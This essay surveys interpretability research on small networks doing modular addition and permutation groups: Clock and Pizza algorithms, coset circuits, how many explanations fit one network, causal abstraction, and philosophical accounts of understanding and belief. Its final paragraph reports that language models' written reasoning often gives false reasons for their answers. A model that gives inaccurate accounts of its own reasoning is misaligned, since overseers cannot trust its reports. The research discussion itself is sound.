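In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and found neurons that check which coset the answer belongs to. Here, a typical coset is the set of all shuffles that move a ball from one particular cup to another. They found no sign that the network multiplied tables, except for one-entry tables containing 1 or −1.

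Suppose a neuron checks whether the ball in cup 1 ends up in cup 3. The first shuffle moves that ball to cup m, and the second fills cup 3 with the ball from cup n. If m and n are the same, the ball ends up in cup 3. The neuron can get n from one input and −m from the other, so its preactivation is n − m, which is zero exactly when the two match. ReLU removes negative values, so the neuron is active only when n is larger than m. In that case the ball is not in cup 3, and the neuron's output weights favor the answers that put it elsewhere. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where m is larger. Nine such checks, one for each pair of starting and ending cups, are enough to identify the combined shuffle, and with five objects there are 25.

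In the three-cup example, we cannot tell from the scores which procedure a network uses. We can score a candidate by how many balls it puts in the same cup as the right answer. The right answer scores 3, a candidate one swap away scores 1, and a candidate one rotation away scores 0. Each of these is one higher than the corresponding table score. Stander and colleagues make a similar point about five objects, where counting shared cosets also produces logits that correlate with the table scores.

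They therefore tested their account by changing 128 trained networks. Swapping the embeddings of the two inputs reduced accuracy to about 1 percent. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0, while reversing both left it at 100 percent, as expected if the neurons check whether the contributions cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The coset account explains this improvement, because |n − m| covers both cases at once.

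### A combined account

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that each of the earlier accounts describes part of the mechanism. In the three-cup example, their account uses three arrows from the center of the triangle to its corners. Each of the six rotations and reflections moves these arrows onto one another. An input neuron measures where one of the arrows ends up along a fixed direction. The arrow can end up in only three places, so the neuron has at most three values and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. The values are also weighted sums of numbers from the matching table, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any set of input weights with both properties must have this structure.

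The full circuit needs one neuron for each pair of arrows, so three objects need nine neurons and the usual five objects, with five arrows, need 25. In this circuit, each candidate's score depends only on its difference from the right answer. The same is true of the ideal Clock, but the ideal Pizza's scores also depend on the distance between a and b.

The combined account also explains a pattern in Chughtai and colleagues' results. For five objects, there are two sets of 4 × 4 tables, and networks learn one much more often than the other. The more common set needs at least five arrows and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten arrows and 100 neurons.

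To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without testing it on every pair. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. For 45 of these, the combined account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent, and the calculation took about a third as long as testing every pair. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks lacked some of the neurons or measured the arrows along inconsistent directions. The coset account alone guaranteed nothing for any of the 100.

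The coset account may still be right, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have translated it too pessimistically. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction. Those interventions therefore support the account less strongly than they first appear to. Interchange interventions could likewise be weaker evidence for a Clock than they appear, since a Pizza can pass the simplest of them.

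McCracken and colleagues' conjecture about other groups relies on Stander and colleagues' coset circuits. All the networks Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that were nearly constant on cosets, so they all run the same algorithm by that standard, but only about half clearly do by the standard of the combined account. The coset description fits more networks, but so far only the combined account has been precise enough to be used in a proof that a network gets its answers right.

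## Whether a network's internals single out one algorithm

The main network of Yip and colleagues fits several descriptions. Its neurons average points like a Pizza's, its logits look like a Clock's, and it also fits the looser aCRT template. Researchers have also described such networks as approximating an integral and as holding a vote among neurons. These could all be correct accounts of one process at different levels of detail. They could also be competing accounts that the evidence cannot distinguish, in which case looking inside a network would not be enough to find out which algorithm it runs.

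### Integration and voting

Yip and colleagues picture their integral as the area under a curve, estimated by adding up thin rectangles, one from each neuron. A rectangle's height depends on how its neuron responds to the inputs, and its width depends on the neuron's weights.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every input through the neurons. With p = 59, a single layer of MLP weights needs about 228 million multiplications to process all 3,481 sums. Yip and colleagues argue that someone who has to check an explanation this way is still treating the MLP as a black box. They calculate an upper limit on the integral's error without running every input, in a number of steps that grows only with the number of weights. The integral explains how the network carries out one of the Pizza's steps, so it doesn't replace the Pizza.

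The voting account comes from *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, which studies a network that adds its two inputs and passes the result to one layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The modulus is 23. To simplify the mathematics, the paper replaces ReLU with squaring. A neuron with phase φ then adds to the score of candidate c an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos w(a + b − c) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

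The first term in the brackets favors the right answer and is the same for every neuron of that frequency. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and cancel out if the phases are spread evenly around the circle. The paper calls this majority voting.

Three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° are enough to show how it works on the 12-hour clock. For 10 + 3, their squared responses are 0.25, 0.134 and 0.018. The first neuron's output weights are highest for candidate 0, the second's for 4 and the third's for 8, so no neuron gives its highest score to the correct answer, 1. But the weighted sum gives candidate 1 a score of 0.201, ahead of 0.174 for candidates 0 and 2. The word "majority" is slightly misleading because each neuron always scores the same candidate highest, and the inputs change only the size of its contribution.

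With ReLU instead of squaring, only the first of the three neurons would be active, and the answer would be 0. In Yip and colleagues' terms, three rectangles are too few to approximate the area. The votes cancel properly when the sum over neurons is close to the integral, so the two accounts describe the same sum.

The paper also tests a trained ReLU network with other activation functions, leaving its weights unchanged. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with absolute values and with squares. It fell to about 4 percent, no better than guessing, with functions such as x or x³, which give opposite outputs for opposite inputs. The same weights can therefore work with the Pizza's absolute values or with the squares that give the Clock's products, so nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the network multiplies.

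Squaring also produces waves in *a* alone and in *b* alone, which affect the scores. If neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies evenly, the formula for 3 + 10 modulo 23 gives the right answer, 13, a score of 10.5 on a suitable scale. The candidates 6 and 20 (twice 3 and twice 10) score 4.75, and all the others score −1. The aCRT template would not predict this pattern, since it assumes few frequencies. But that is a difference between networks, and McCracken and colleagues' simplest MLPs also use every frequency.

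Most of these accounts are compatible for a network with only a few frequencies. The aCRT describes how several circles narrow down the answer, the Pizza describes what happens to two points on one circle, and integration and voting describe how the neurons for that circle divide the computation. But the Clock and the Pizza conflict because they give different accounts of the same step.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

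Researchers usually stop once they find one explanation that passes their tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many other explanations would also have passed. They borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics to mean that the evidence and the criteria for an explanation together single out one explanation.

To make a complete search possible, they trained very small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation has to specify an algorithm built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, and where each gate is in the network.

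They first tested every part of the network (a circuit) on its own and kept those that still computed XOR. For each of these circuits, they looked for every way of assigning gates to its neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. This gave 85 circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or roughly 45,500 explanations. They then started from two formulas for XOR and tried to match the formulas' gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 matches that passed the interchange interventions perfectly, including matches for both formulas.

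Several circuits reproduced the network's answers, and even a single circuit had more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the causal test, and the same algorithm could pass it in different parts of the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a place in the network, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The circuit counts may be too low because the search skipped circuits that contained most of the network.

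A list of 24 interpretations of one circuit suggests that some of this freedom comes from requiring every variable to be 0 or 1. In half of the interpretations, the first neuron computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1), and in the other half it computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). The neuron's activation apparently falls in two steps as more inputs become 1. A threshold of −0.003 between "0" and "1" makes the neuron a NAND gate, and a threshold of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate. The network applies neither threshold, since it passes on the graded value.

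### From Boolean functions to modular addition

Accidental matches should be much rarer in modular addition than in XOR. XOR has only four inputs, so a binary variable can follow just 16 patterns, and many candidates will fit by luck. In a Clock with p = 59, the variable for the sum must take the correct one of 59 values on each of 3,481 inputs. Méloux and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates.

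Their least worrying result, that several circuits can do the same job, probably does carry over. Suppose a network has five circles and any three are enough for perfect accuracy. It then contains 16 circuits that pass the test (ten with three circles, five with four and one with all five), but all 16 add numbers in the same way. But when *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make in this kind of analysis, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

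More than one algorithm can pass a causal test on the same network, and this is the result that matters most for the Clock and the Pizza. In modular addition, for example, a Pizza with a single circle passes the simplest interchange test for a Clock. So we can infer little from the Boolean counts about how many explanations Model A has, but they show that passing a test is weak evidence that no other explanation would have passed.

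Using a larger network may not remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that each reproduced those layers' output. But those layers had only three neurons each before the single output.

The researchers doubt that a preference for simplicity would single out one explanation, because an entirely different explanation might be only one neuron larger than the simplest. They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. An interpretationist can easily accept that there is more than one explanation. A realist has to say either that one explanation is true although the tests cannot identify it, or that the competing explanations agree on everything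 the causal structure determines.

### Axioms for a valid interpretation

The realist could also ask for stricter tests. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. One translation turns the network's activations into the program's variables, and another turns the variables back into activations. The program has to meet four conditions, or axioms, on nearly all inputs:

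- If the program runs from the start, its state after each step matches the network's translated state.
- If a single step of the program starts from the network's own translated state, it also produces a matching state.
- If the program does the first part of the work and the network finishes, the network's answer stays the same.
- If the program replaces only one step in the middle, the answer also stays the same.

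The first and third conditions catch small errors that build up from step to step. Palumbo and colleagues believe the four conditions are necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

The researchers tested the axioms on a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. It relies on 34 neurons, each of which responds to certain assignments of "true" and "false" to the variables. One explanation gives each neuron a list of assignments that activate it. A more complicated one uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The trees predicted the neurons' joint state more accurately, getting it wrong for about 18 percent of formulas, compared with about 31 percent for the lists. But the lists were better at preserving the network's answers. When the researchers put the predicted states into the network, the lists changed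 only 0.3 percent of its answers, compared with about 1.3 percent for the trees. The axioms measure both kinds of error but don't determine which explanation is better overall.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested the Clock explanation of Nanda and colleagues' network. According to this explanation, the network's second step computes the cosine and sine of w(a + b) at five frequencies. When they counted two states as equal if they had the same effects on everything that followed, the explanation matched the network on every test input. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate was 1, the worst possible.

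Rounding is a strict test, because if each of the ten values were off by only 0.02, at least one would round differently in almost 90 percent of sums. The lenient test is too weak, because an ideal Pizza would probably pass it as a Clock. After the Pizza doubles the angle, its state on each circle is the Clock's state multiplied by a positive factor, which leaves the top answer unchanged. Using the axioms to decide whether this network is a Clock therefore requires a standard of precision between these two, which the axioms do not supply.

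### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers discussed an extreme version of this problem long before the work on modular addition. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an idealized machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules.

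One simple automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is open to outside influences such as heat and gravity, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can record its state in each of four successive minutes, then call the first and third states A and the second and fourth B. Under these labels the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does.

If the automaton takes inputs and gives outputs, the labels have to match those, but Putnam thought we could still label the states in between however we liked. A stored table of sums would then implement the Clock, because we could give the label "the point for 11" to whatever state the table is in when we look up 40 + 30. Weak and strong equivalence would be the same, and Zhong and colleagues would have nothing to disagree about with their critics.

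David Chalmers replied that labels for what actually happened are not enough, because the system must also be one that would have followed the automaton's rules if it had been in a different state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that Chalmers also gives the automaton's state several components, and that the physical system must have corresponding parts that affect one another in the same pattern.

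This excludes the rock, since the labels don't specify what it would have done if it had started in state B. It also excludes the stored table, which only looks up the pair and has no internal state for the first number's point on the circle. A Clock has such a state, and moving the point from the position of 40 to the position of 41 should raise the answer by one, whatever the second number is.

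Chalmers's reply does not determine whether Model B is a Clock, because the Clock and the Pizza both have the kind of causal structure he requires.

### Choosing the parts

To apply Chalmers's condition, researchers first have to decide what the system's parts are. Geiger and colleagues show that this choice can matter even when two descriptions fit the same system perfectly. In their example, a circuit with four inputs checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. A second circuit computes the answer from all four inputs in one step and copies it to the output. It also checks whether the first two inputs are equal, but doesn't use the result.

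The two circuits seem to be running different algorithms, because changing the result of the first check changes the answer in the first circuit but not in the second. But the first check and the answer together determine the result of the other check, so each state of one circuit corresponds to exactly one state of the other. A physical device that fits one description therefore also fits the other, if we may redefine its variables in this way. Which description we prefer depends on which changes we count as changing only one variable.

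*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction. Under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs lead to different internal states, any network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated translations between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. In one experiment, language models with random weights reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on a task they had never learned, completing sentences about people like John and Mary. Putnam's argument therefore still applies when interventions are included, because the translation itself can supply the algorithm's structure.

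The result does not hold if researchers allow only linear translations, which use weighted sums. Sutter and colleagues accept this but point out that a network may store some information nonlinearly, and that we have no principled rule for how complicated a translation may be.

In the Pizza, for example, the choice of translation decides whether the midpoint counts as the Clock's sum. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum. If the translation may double an angle, we can say that the network has already added the two angles when it averages the points, before any neuron responds. If the translation must be linear, the doubled angle first appears in the output of the neurons.

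### Adding modulo 58 or multiplying modulo 59

Agreement on the parts and the permitted translations would still leave the problem of arbitrary symbols, which make addition modulo 58 look the same as multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 59. To match the two tasks, start with 1 and keep doubling it modulo 59. The result is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 5, 10, 20, 40, 21 and so on, through all 58 nonzero numbers and back to 1. If we number the places in this list from 0 to 57, multiplying two numbers modulo 59 is the same as adding their places modulo 58:

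| Places in the list | Numbers in those places |
|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 13 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| 50 + 10 = 2 | 3 × 21 = 4 |

In the second row, 60 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 58, and 63 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 59.

Suppose a Clock has been trained to add modulo 58. If each token k is relabeled as 2^k modulo 59, so that 6 becomes 5 and 7 becomes 10, the same network with the same weights multiplies modulo 59 without error.

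Interchange interventions cannot distinguish between the two descriptions. Copying the state for 6 + 7 into another run gives 13 under the old labels and 50 under the new ones, as each description predicts. Both descriptions meet Chalmers's condition and all four axioms. Simplicity doesn't favor either one, because both rules are short.

Relabeling the numbers gives more readings than these two. For example, multiplying every label by 3 modulo 58 turns 6 + 7 = 13 into 18 + 21 = 39, which is also correct. In total, there are 28 ways to read the network as adding modulo 58 and 28 ways to read it as multiplying modulo 59. Even the frequency of a circle depends on the labels, which is why McCracken and colleagues could give all their neurons frequency 1 by renaming the numbers.

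The structure does determine which group operation the network computes. No relabeling could turn a network that combines the 120 shuffles of five objects into one that adds modulo 120, because the result of combining shuffles can depend on their order, unlike a sum.

When Méloux and colleagues counted explanations, they treated two as the same if they differed only in swapping 0 and 1, a relabeling they considered trivial. It is trivial if the question is how the gates connect, but less so if the question is what they compute, since swapping 0 and 1 in all the inputs and outputs of an AND gate makes it an OR gate.

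In this example, the network's internals reveal more about its algorithm than about the function it computes. Under either set of labels, the network places two tokens on circles and adds their angles, so it is a Clock whether the function is addition or multiplication.

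## Whether the mechanism matters for claims of understanding and belief

Few people would say that a printed addition table understands addition, even though all its answers are right. Ned Block's conversation machine, which only looks up its replies, raises the same doubt. If understanding depends on how a system gets its answers, a network that works with angles might understand addition even though the table does not. A further question is whether a Clock understands addition better than a Pizza, or has different beliefs about it.

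### Principled understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. In their terms, a model has conceptual understanding when a single internal representation connects different appearances of one thing, such as pictures and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such representations into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorized cases and runs a procedure that gives the right output for a whole class of inputs. Their main example of this is the network in which Nanda and colleagues found the Clock.

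Beckmann and Queloz don't think a general procedure is enough for principled understanding. Language models often contain a circuit called an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, the circuit raises the score of "Jordan" after the next "Michael", and it does the same for random tokens. They don't count this as principled understanding because the circuit doesn't connect any facts, whereas the adding network's circuit connects 12,769 of them.

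They argue that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding. It relies on true connections (the trigonometric identities), brings many sums under one principle, replaces a large store of memorized answers, and works for sums the network has never seen. It also has a wide scope, and the network uses it consistently. They connect weight decay's bias toward simplicity with the condition that understanding be justified.

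A Pizza network meets most of these conditions just as well. The only doubtful one is truth, because the angle-sum identities are exactly true, while |cos t| − |sin t| only approximates cos 2t. But the midpoint of two points on a circle lies exactly on the line through the centre at half the sum of their angles, and the approximation only affects how precisely the neurons read that direction. Nanda and colleagues' network also has to approximate, since ReLU neurons can't multiply two features exactly.

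Beckmann and Queloz write that the model can encode the angle-sum rules directly in the weights of its MLP. This leaves out the difficulty of multiplying features of the two inputs, which the rules require. Their argument that the model understands doesn't depend on this claim, because a different procedure based on true connections would meet the same conditions for understanding.

They are more cautious about language models, in which many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel. They see a hint of this in the adding network's use of five frequencies. The comparison fits a Pizza slightly better than a Clock, because a Pizza's circles have to compensate for one another on sums where one of them is nearly useless. But all the circles follow the same procedure, and none is a shallow shortcut, so this is a weak reason to think that the Pizza understands less.

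Either network would understand very little in any case. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding crystallized, because the circuit no longer changes after training, and contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle for a new kind of problem. A network trained modulo 113 can't switch to modulo 112. It also has almost none of the conceptual understanding that they treat as the foundation for the other kinds, because each number always arrives as the same token and there are no different appearances to connect. Kim and colleagues' diffusion network comes closer to conceptual understanding, because it had to handle 256 pictures of each letter.

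### An internal model of addition

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition meant for machines as well as people. A system understands a property of some target if it meets four conditions:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorizing it.
- Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the target.
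- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For modular addition, the property is which answer is correct for each pair of numbers. The links include the assignment of tokens to numbers and the rule that the candidate with the highest score is the answer. Freeborn counts such links as part of the system if they are fixed in normal use. He can therefore answer the problem of arbitrary labels by saying that the same weights could understand addition modulo 58 with one set of labels and multiplication modulo 59 with another.

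To distinguish tracking from memorizing, he uses Dennett's idea that a real pattern allows a shorter description than a full list. In his notation, a hypothesis H compresses the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is the length of a description in bits, and L(D | H) is what remains to be described once we have the hypothesis.

If H is the full set of weights, Freeborn's network fails this test. The answers to all 12,769 sums modulo 113 fit into about 87,000 bits, while a network with the dimensions he gives has more than 400,000 parameters. He therefore refers to an effective description length, which should not grow in proportion to the number of examples. Both Clocks and Pizzas can pass on that basis, because at a fixed width each increase of one in the modulus p adds a constant number of embedding and output weights, while the table of answers grows with the square of p.

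Freeborn trained this network, a two-layer transformer, on 60 percent of the sums until it grokked the task, and then examined its logits. For each candidate answer, the logits for all pairs (a, b) form a square grid, which he split into two-dimensional waves. A small number of waves dominated, whereas we would expect many waves of similar strength if the network had stored its answers one by one. Freeborn concludes that the network tracks the sum of its inputs and calls this an especially clear case of understanding.

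He doesn't try to identify the circuit, and an ideal Pizza would also have a few dominant waves. They would differ somewhat from the Clock's, as we can see by splitting the Pizza formula into waves:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c) ≈ 0.64 · cos w(a + b − c) + 0.21 · cos(2wa − wc) + 0.21 · cos(2wb − wc)

The Clock has only the wave in a + b. The Pizza also has a wave in a alone and another in b alone, each a third as strong as the wave in a + b, and some weaker waves that the approximation leaves out. Its logits therefore depend on more than the sum. But a companion circle 0.42 times as strong as the main circle would cancel the waves in a alone and b alone, and the Pizza would then look much like a Clock in this analysis.

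Freeborn's other test for memorization is robustness. The system's predictions should stay approximately the same when we change something that doesn't affect the property. With p = 59, for example, we can replace 13 + 13 with 0 + 26, which has the same answer. The right answer keeps its full lead in an ideal Clock but loses most of it in an ideal Pizza with Model A's three main circles. Both still answer 26, so both pass. Freeborn thinks understanding comes in degrees, so someone who counted confidence as part of the prediction could say the Clock understands addition slightly better. Model A's failures under circle isolation wouldn't count against it here, because the test changes the problem or its presentation, not the network's internals.

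By both definitions, trained Clocks and Pizzas understand modular addition and a stored table doesn't. So whether a system understands modular addition depends on its mechanism, but it hardly matters whether that mechanism is a Clock or a Pizza.

The definitions may disagree about the networks trained on partly wrong answers, which couldn't add even though their idealized copies could. Freeborn would deny that these networks understand addition, because he doesn't credit a system with what only a researcher's later analysis can derive. Beckmann and Queloz allow that a circuit responsible for understanding may be present while cruder mechanisms overwhelm it. They cite research on language models that contain a circuit for valid reasoning but are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are implausible. The addition networks are a similar case only if they actually run the procedure.

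### What a record of beliefs would contain

Someone could believe that 10 + 3 = 1 only because a teacher said so, without understanding addition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to recover a system's propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Believing that it is hot outside and wanting it to be hot outside are different attitudes to the same proposition. He argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough for safety. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We would also need to know whether that proposition was a goal or only something the system was considering.

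His long-term challenge is thought logging, or building a tool that records a system's most important attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, the judgment that a certain queen move will win (with a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.8), and the goal of making that move. For an adding network, the log might contain only the judgment that 10 + 3 = 1.

Chalmers compares three ways of working out a system's attitudes. Davidson starts from behavior and Lewis from all the physical facts. For AI systems, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, including the system's algorithm and current states, and relevant facts about its environment. The whole-system version of interpretationism uses nearly the same evidence. But Chalmers leaves open what makes an attribution correct, and discusses theories based on the information a state carries and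 on how the system uses it. A realist about beliefs could therefore use the same log, though a strict realist might require beliefs to be basic parts of the system's machinery, which Chalmers doesn't.

The starting point is less secure than it sounds, because Zhong and colleagues and their critics disagree about which algorithm the networks use. For neural networks, Chalmers lists the relevant facts as the structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Nobody disputes those facts, but classifying the algorithm as "Clock" or "Pizza" requires interpreting them.

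One objection to Chalmers's program is that it would describe two differently built networks in the same way. A Clock, a Pizza and a stored table could all have "judges that 10 + 3 = 1" in their logs. The Clock and the Pizza might still differ in their credences. Chalmers takes credences to correspond to a system's probabilities, and for sums such as 0 + 26 an ideal Pizza assigns a much lower probability to its answer than an ideal Clock does. For trained networks, though, both logs would normally record near certainty. A table that stored a network's logits would match its credences exactly.

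Chalmers can accept this result. He treats finding a system's algorithm and finding its attitudes as separate projects, and thinks the algorithm will often predict behavior better than the attitudes will. He also suggests logging the mechanism behind each attitude, which would distinguish the three systems. Without that information, the log would not show whether a system understands addition.

A more serious difficulty arises if interpretationism is true, because two interpretations may fit a system equally well, leaving no unique set of attitudes for the log to recover. The network that adds modulo 58 has 56 possible readings. On one, it judges that 6 + 7 = 13, and on another, that 5 × 10 = 50. Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on use often leave several interpretations open. Theories based on information may not settle the choice either, since he thinks they work less well for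 abstract concepts such as addition.

He could respond in two ways. The interpreter could take the environment into account, which here means looking at how people use the tokens. Or the log could include only narrow content, which depends on nothing outside the system. For this network, narrow content could include only what all 56 readings have in common. That would be enough to predict which token the network will output, but the log could not contain a belief about addition.

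Chalmers also avoids some of the debate about whether AI systems have minds by using a broader category of generalized attitudes. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal without having beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. By this standard, an adding network can probably represent an answer, but it is harder to say that it has a goal. A thermostat keeps responding until the room is warm enough, while the network outputs an answer and stops, whether or not the answer is right.

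### Which tests an adding network fails

Beliefs in the ordinary sense have stricter requirements. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet all five conditions on representation that they take from existing theories. Internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

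One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained a separate classifier to read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. This doesn't show that the model uses what the classifier finds because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the classifier might recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. Researchers therefore also changed the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board.

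A network trained on modular addition meets three of the five conditions fairly clearly. Removing its key frequencies ruins its answers, its circles mirror the structure of modular addition, and training selected those circles. Pizza networks meet these three conditions as well as Clock networks do.

The information condition uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. This has the odd result that every state of every system carries the information that 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, because that is true whatever state the system is in. We can use this definition only to test for something that varies, such as which numbers the network received.

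The network does worst on reasoning. Someone who believes that 10 + 3 = 1 on a clock can infer that 1 − 3 = 10, or that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. The network takes two numbers and returns a third, and it can't use the result as a premise.

The network also lacks the dispositions to act that Goldstein and Levinstein consider necessary for beliefs and desires. They assess language models under interpretationism and under representationalism, which includes Fodor's theory of belief. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's text is stable enough that the best explanation of it is that it promotes goals. They find the behavior of language models in games suggestive but not decisive.

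An adding network's perfectly stable answers are not enough to show that it has beliefs. An interpretationist has little reason to attribute beliefs to it, because saying that it wants to answer correctly adds nothing to the prediction that it will add. Dennett makes the same point about attributing beliefs to a lectern. A representationalist could accept that the network's circles represent numbers but would find no desires that might combine with those representations to produce an action. Replacing a Clock with a Pizza would not change either conclusion.

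### Addition in language models

Large language models also seem to use periodic features for ordinary addition, along with other methods. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 that found operations at several frequencies or, equivalently, several moduli. They also summarize Anthropic's research on how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism puts the sum at around 92, others determine its final digits, and together they give 95. The last digit is a sum modulo 10, so a circle can supply it, but that circle can't distinguish 95 from 85, which is why an estimate of size is useful. Freeborn cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that language models neither memorize arithmetic patterns nor learn the true rules. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama even handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. Asking a model how it adds doesn't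 reliably reveal which of these methods it uses. Chalmers cites evidence that models' written reasoning often gives false reasons for their answers, so if a model writes that it carries the one, researchers still need to check whether anything inside it works that way.
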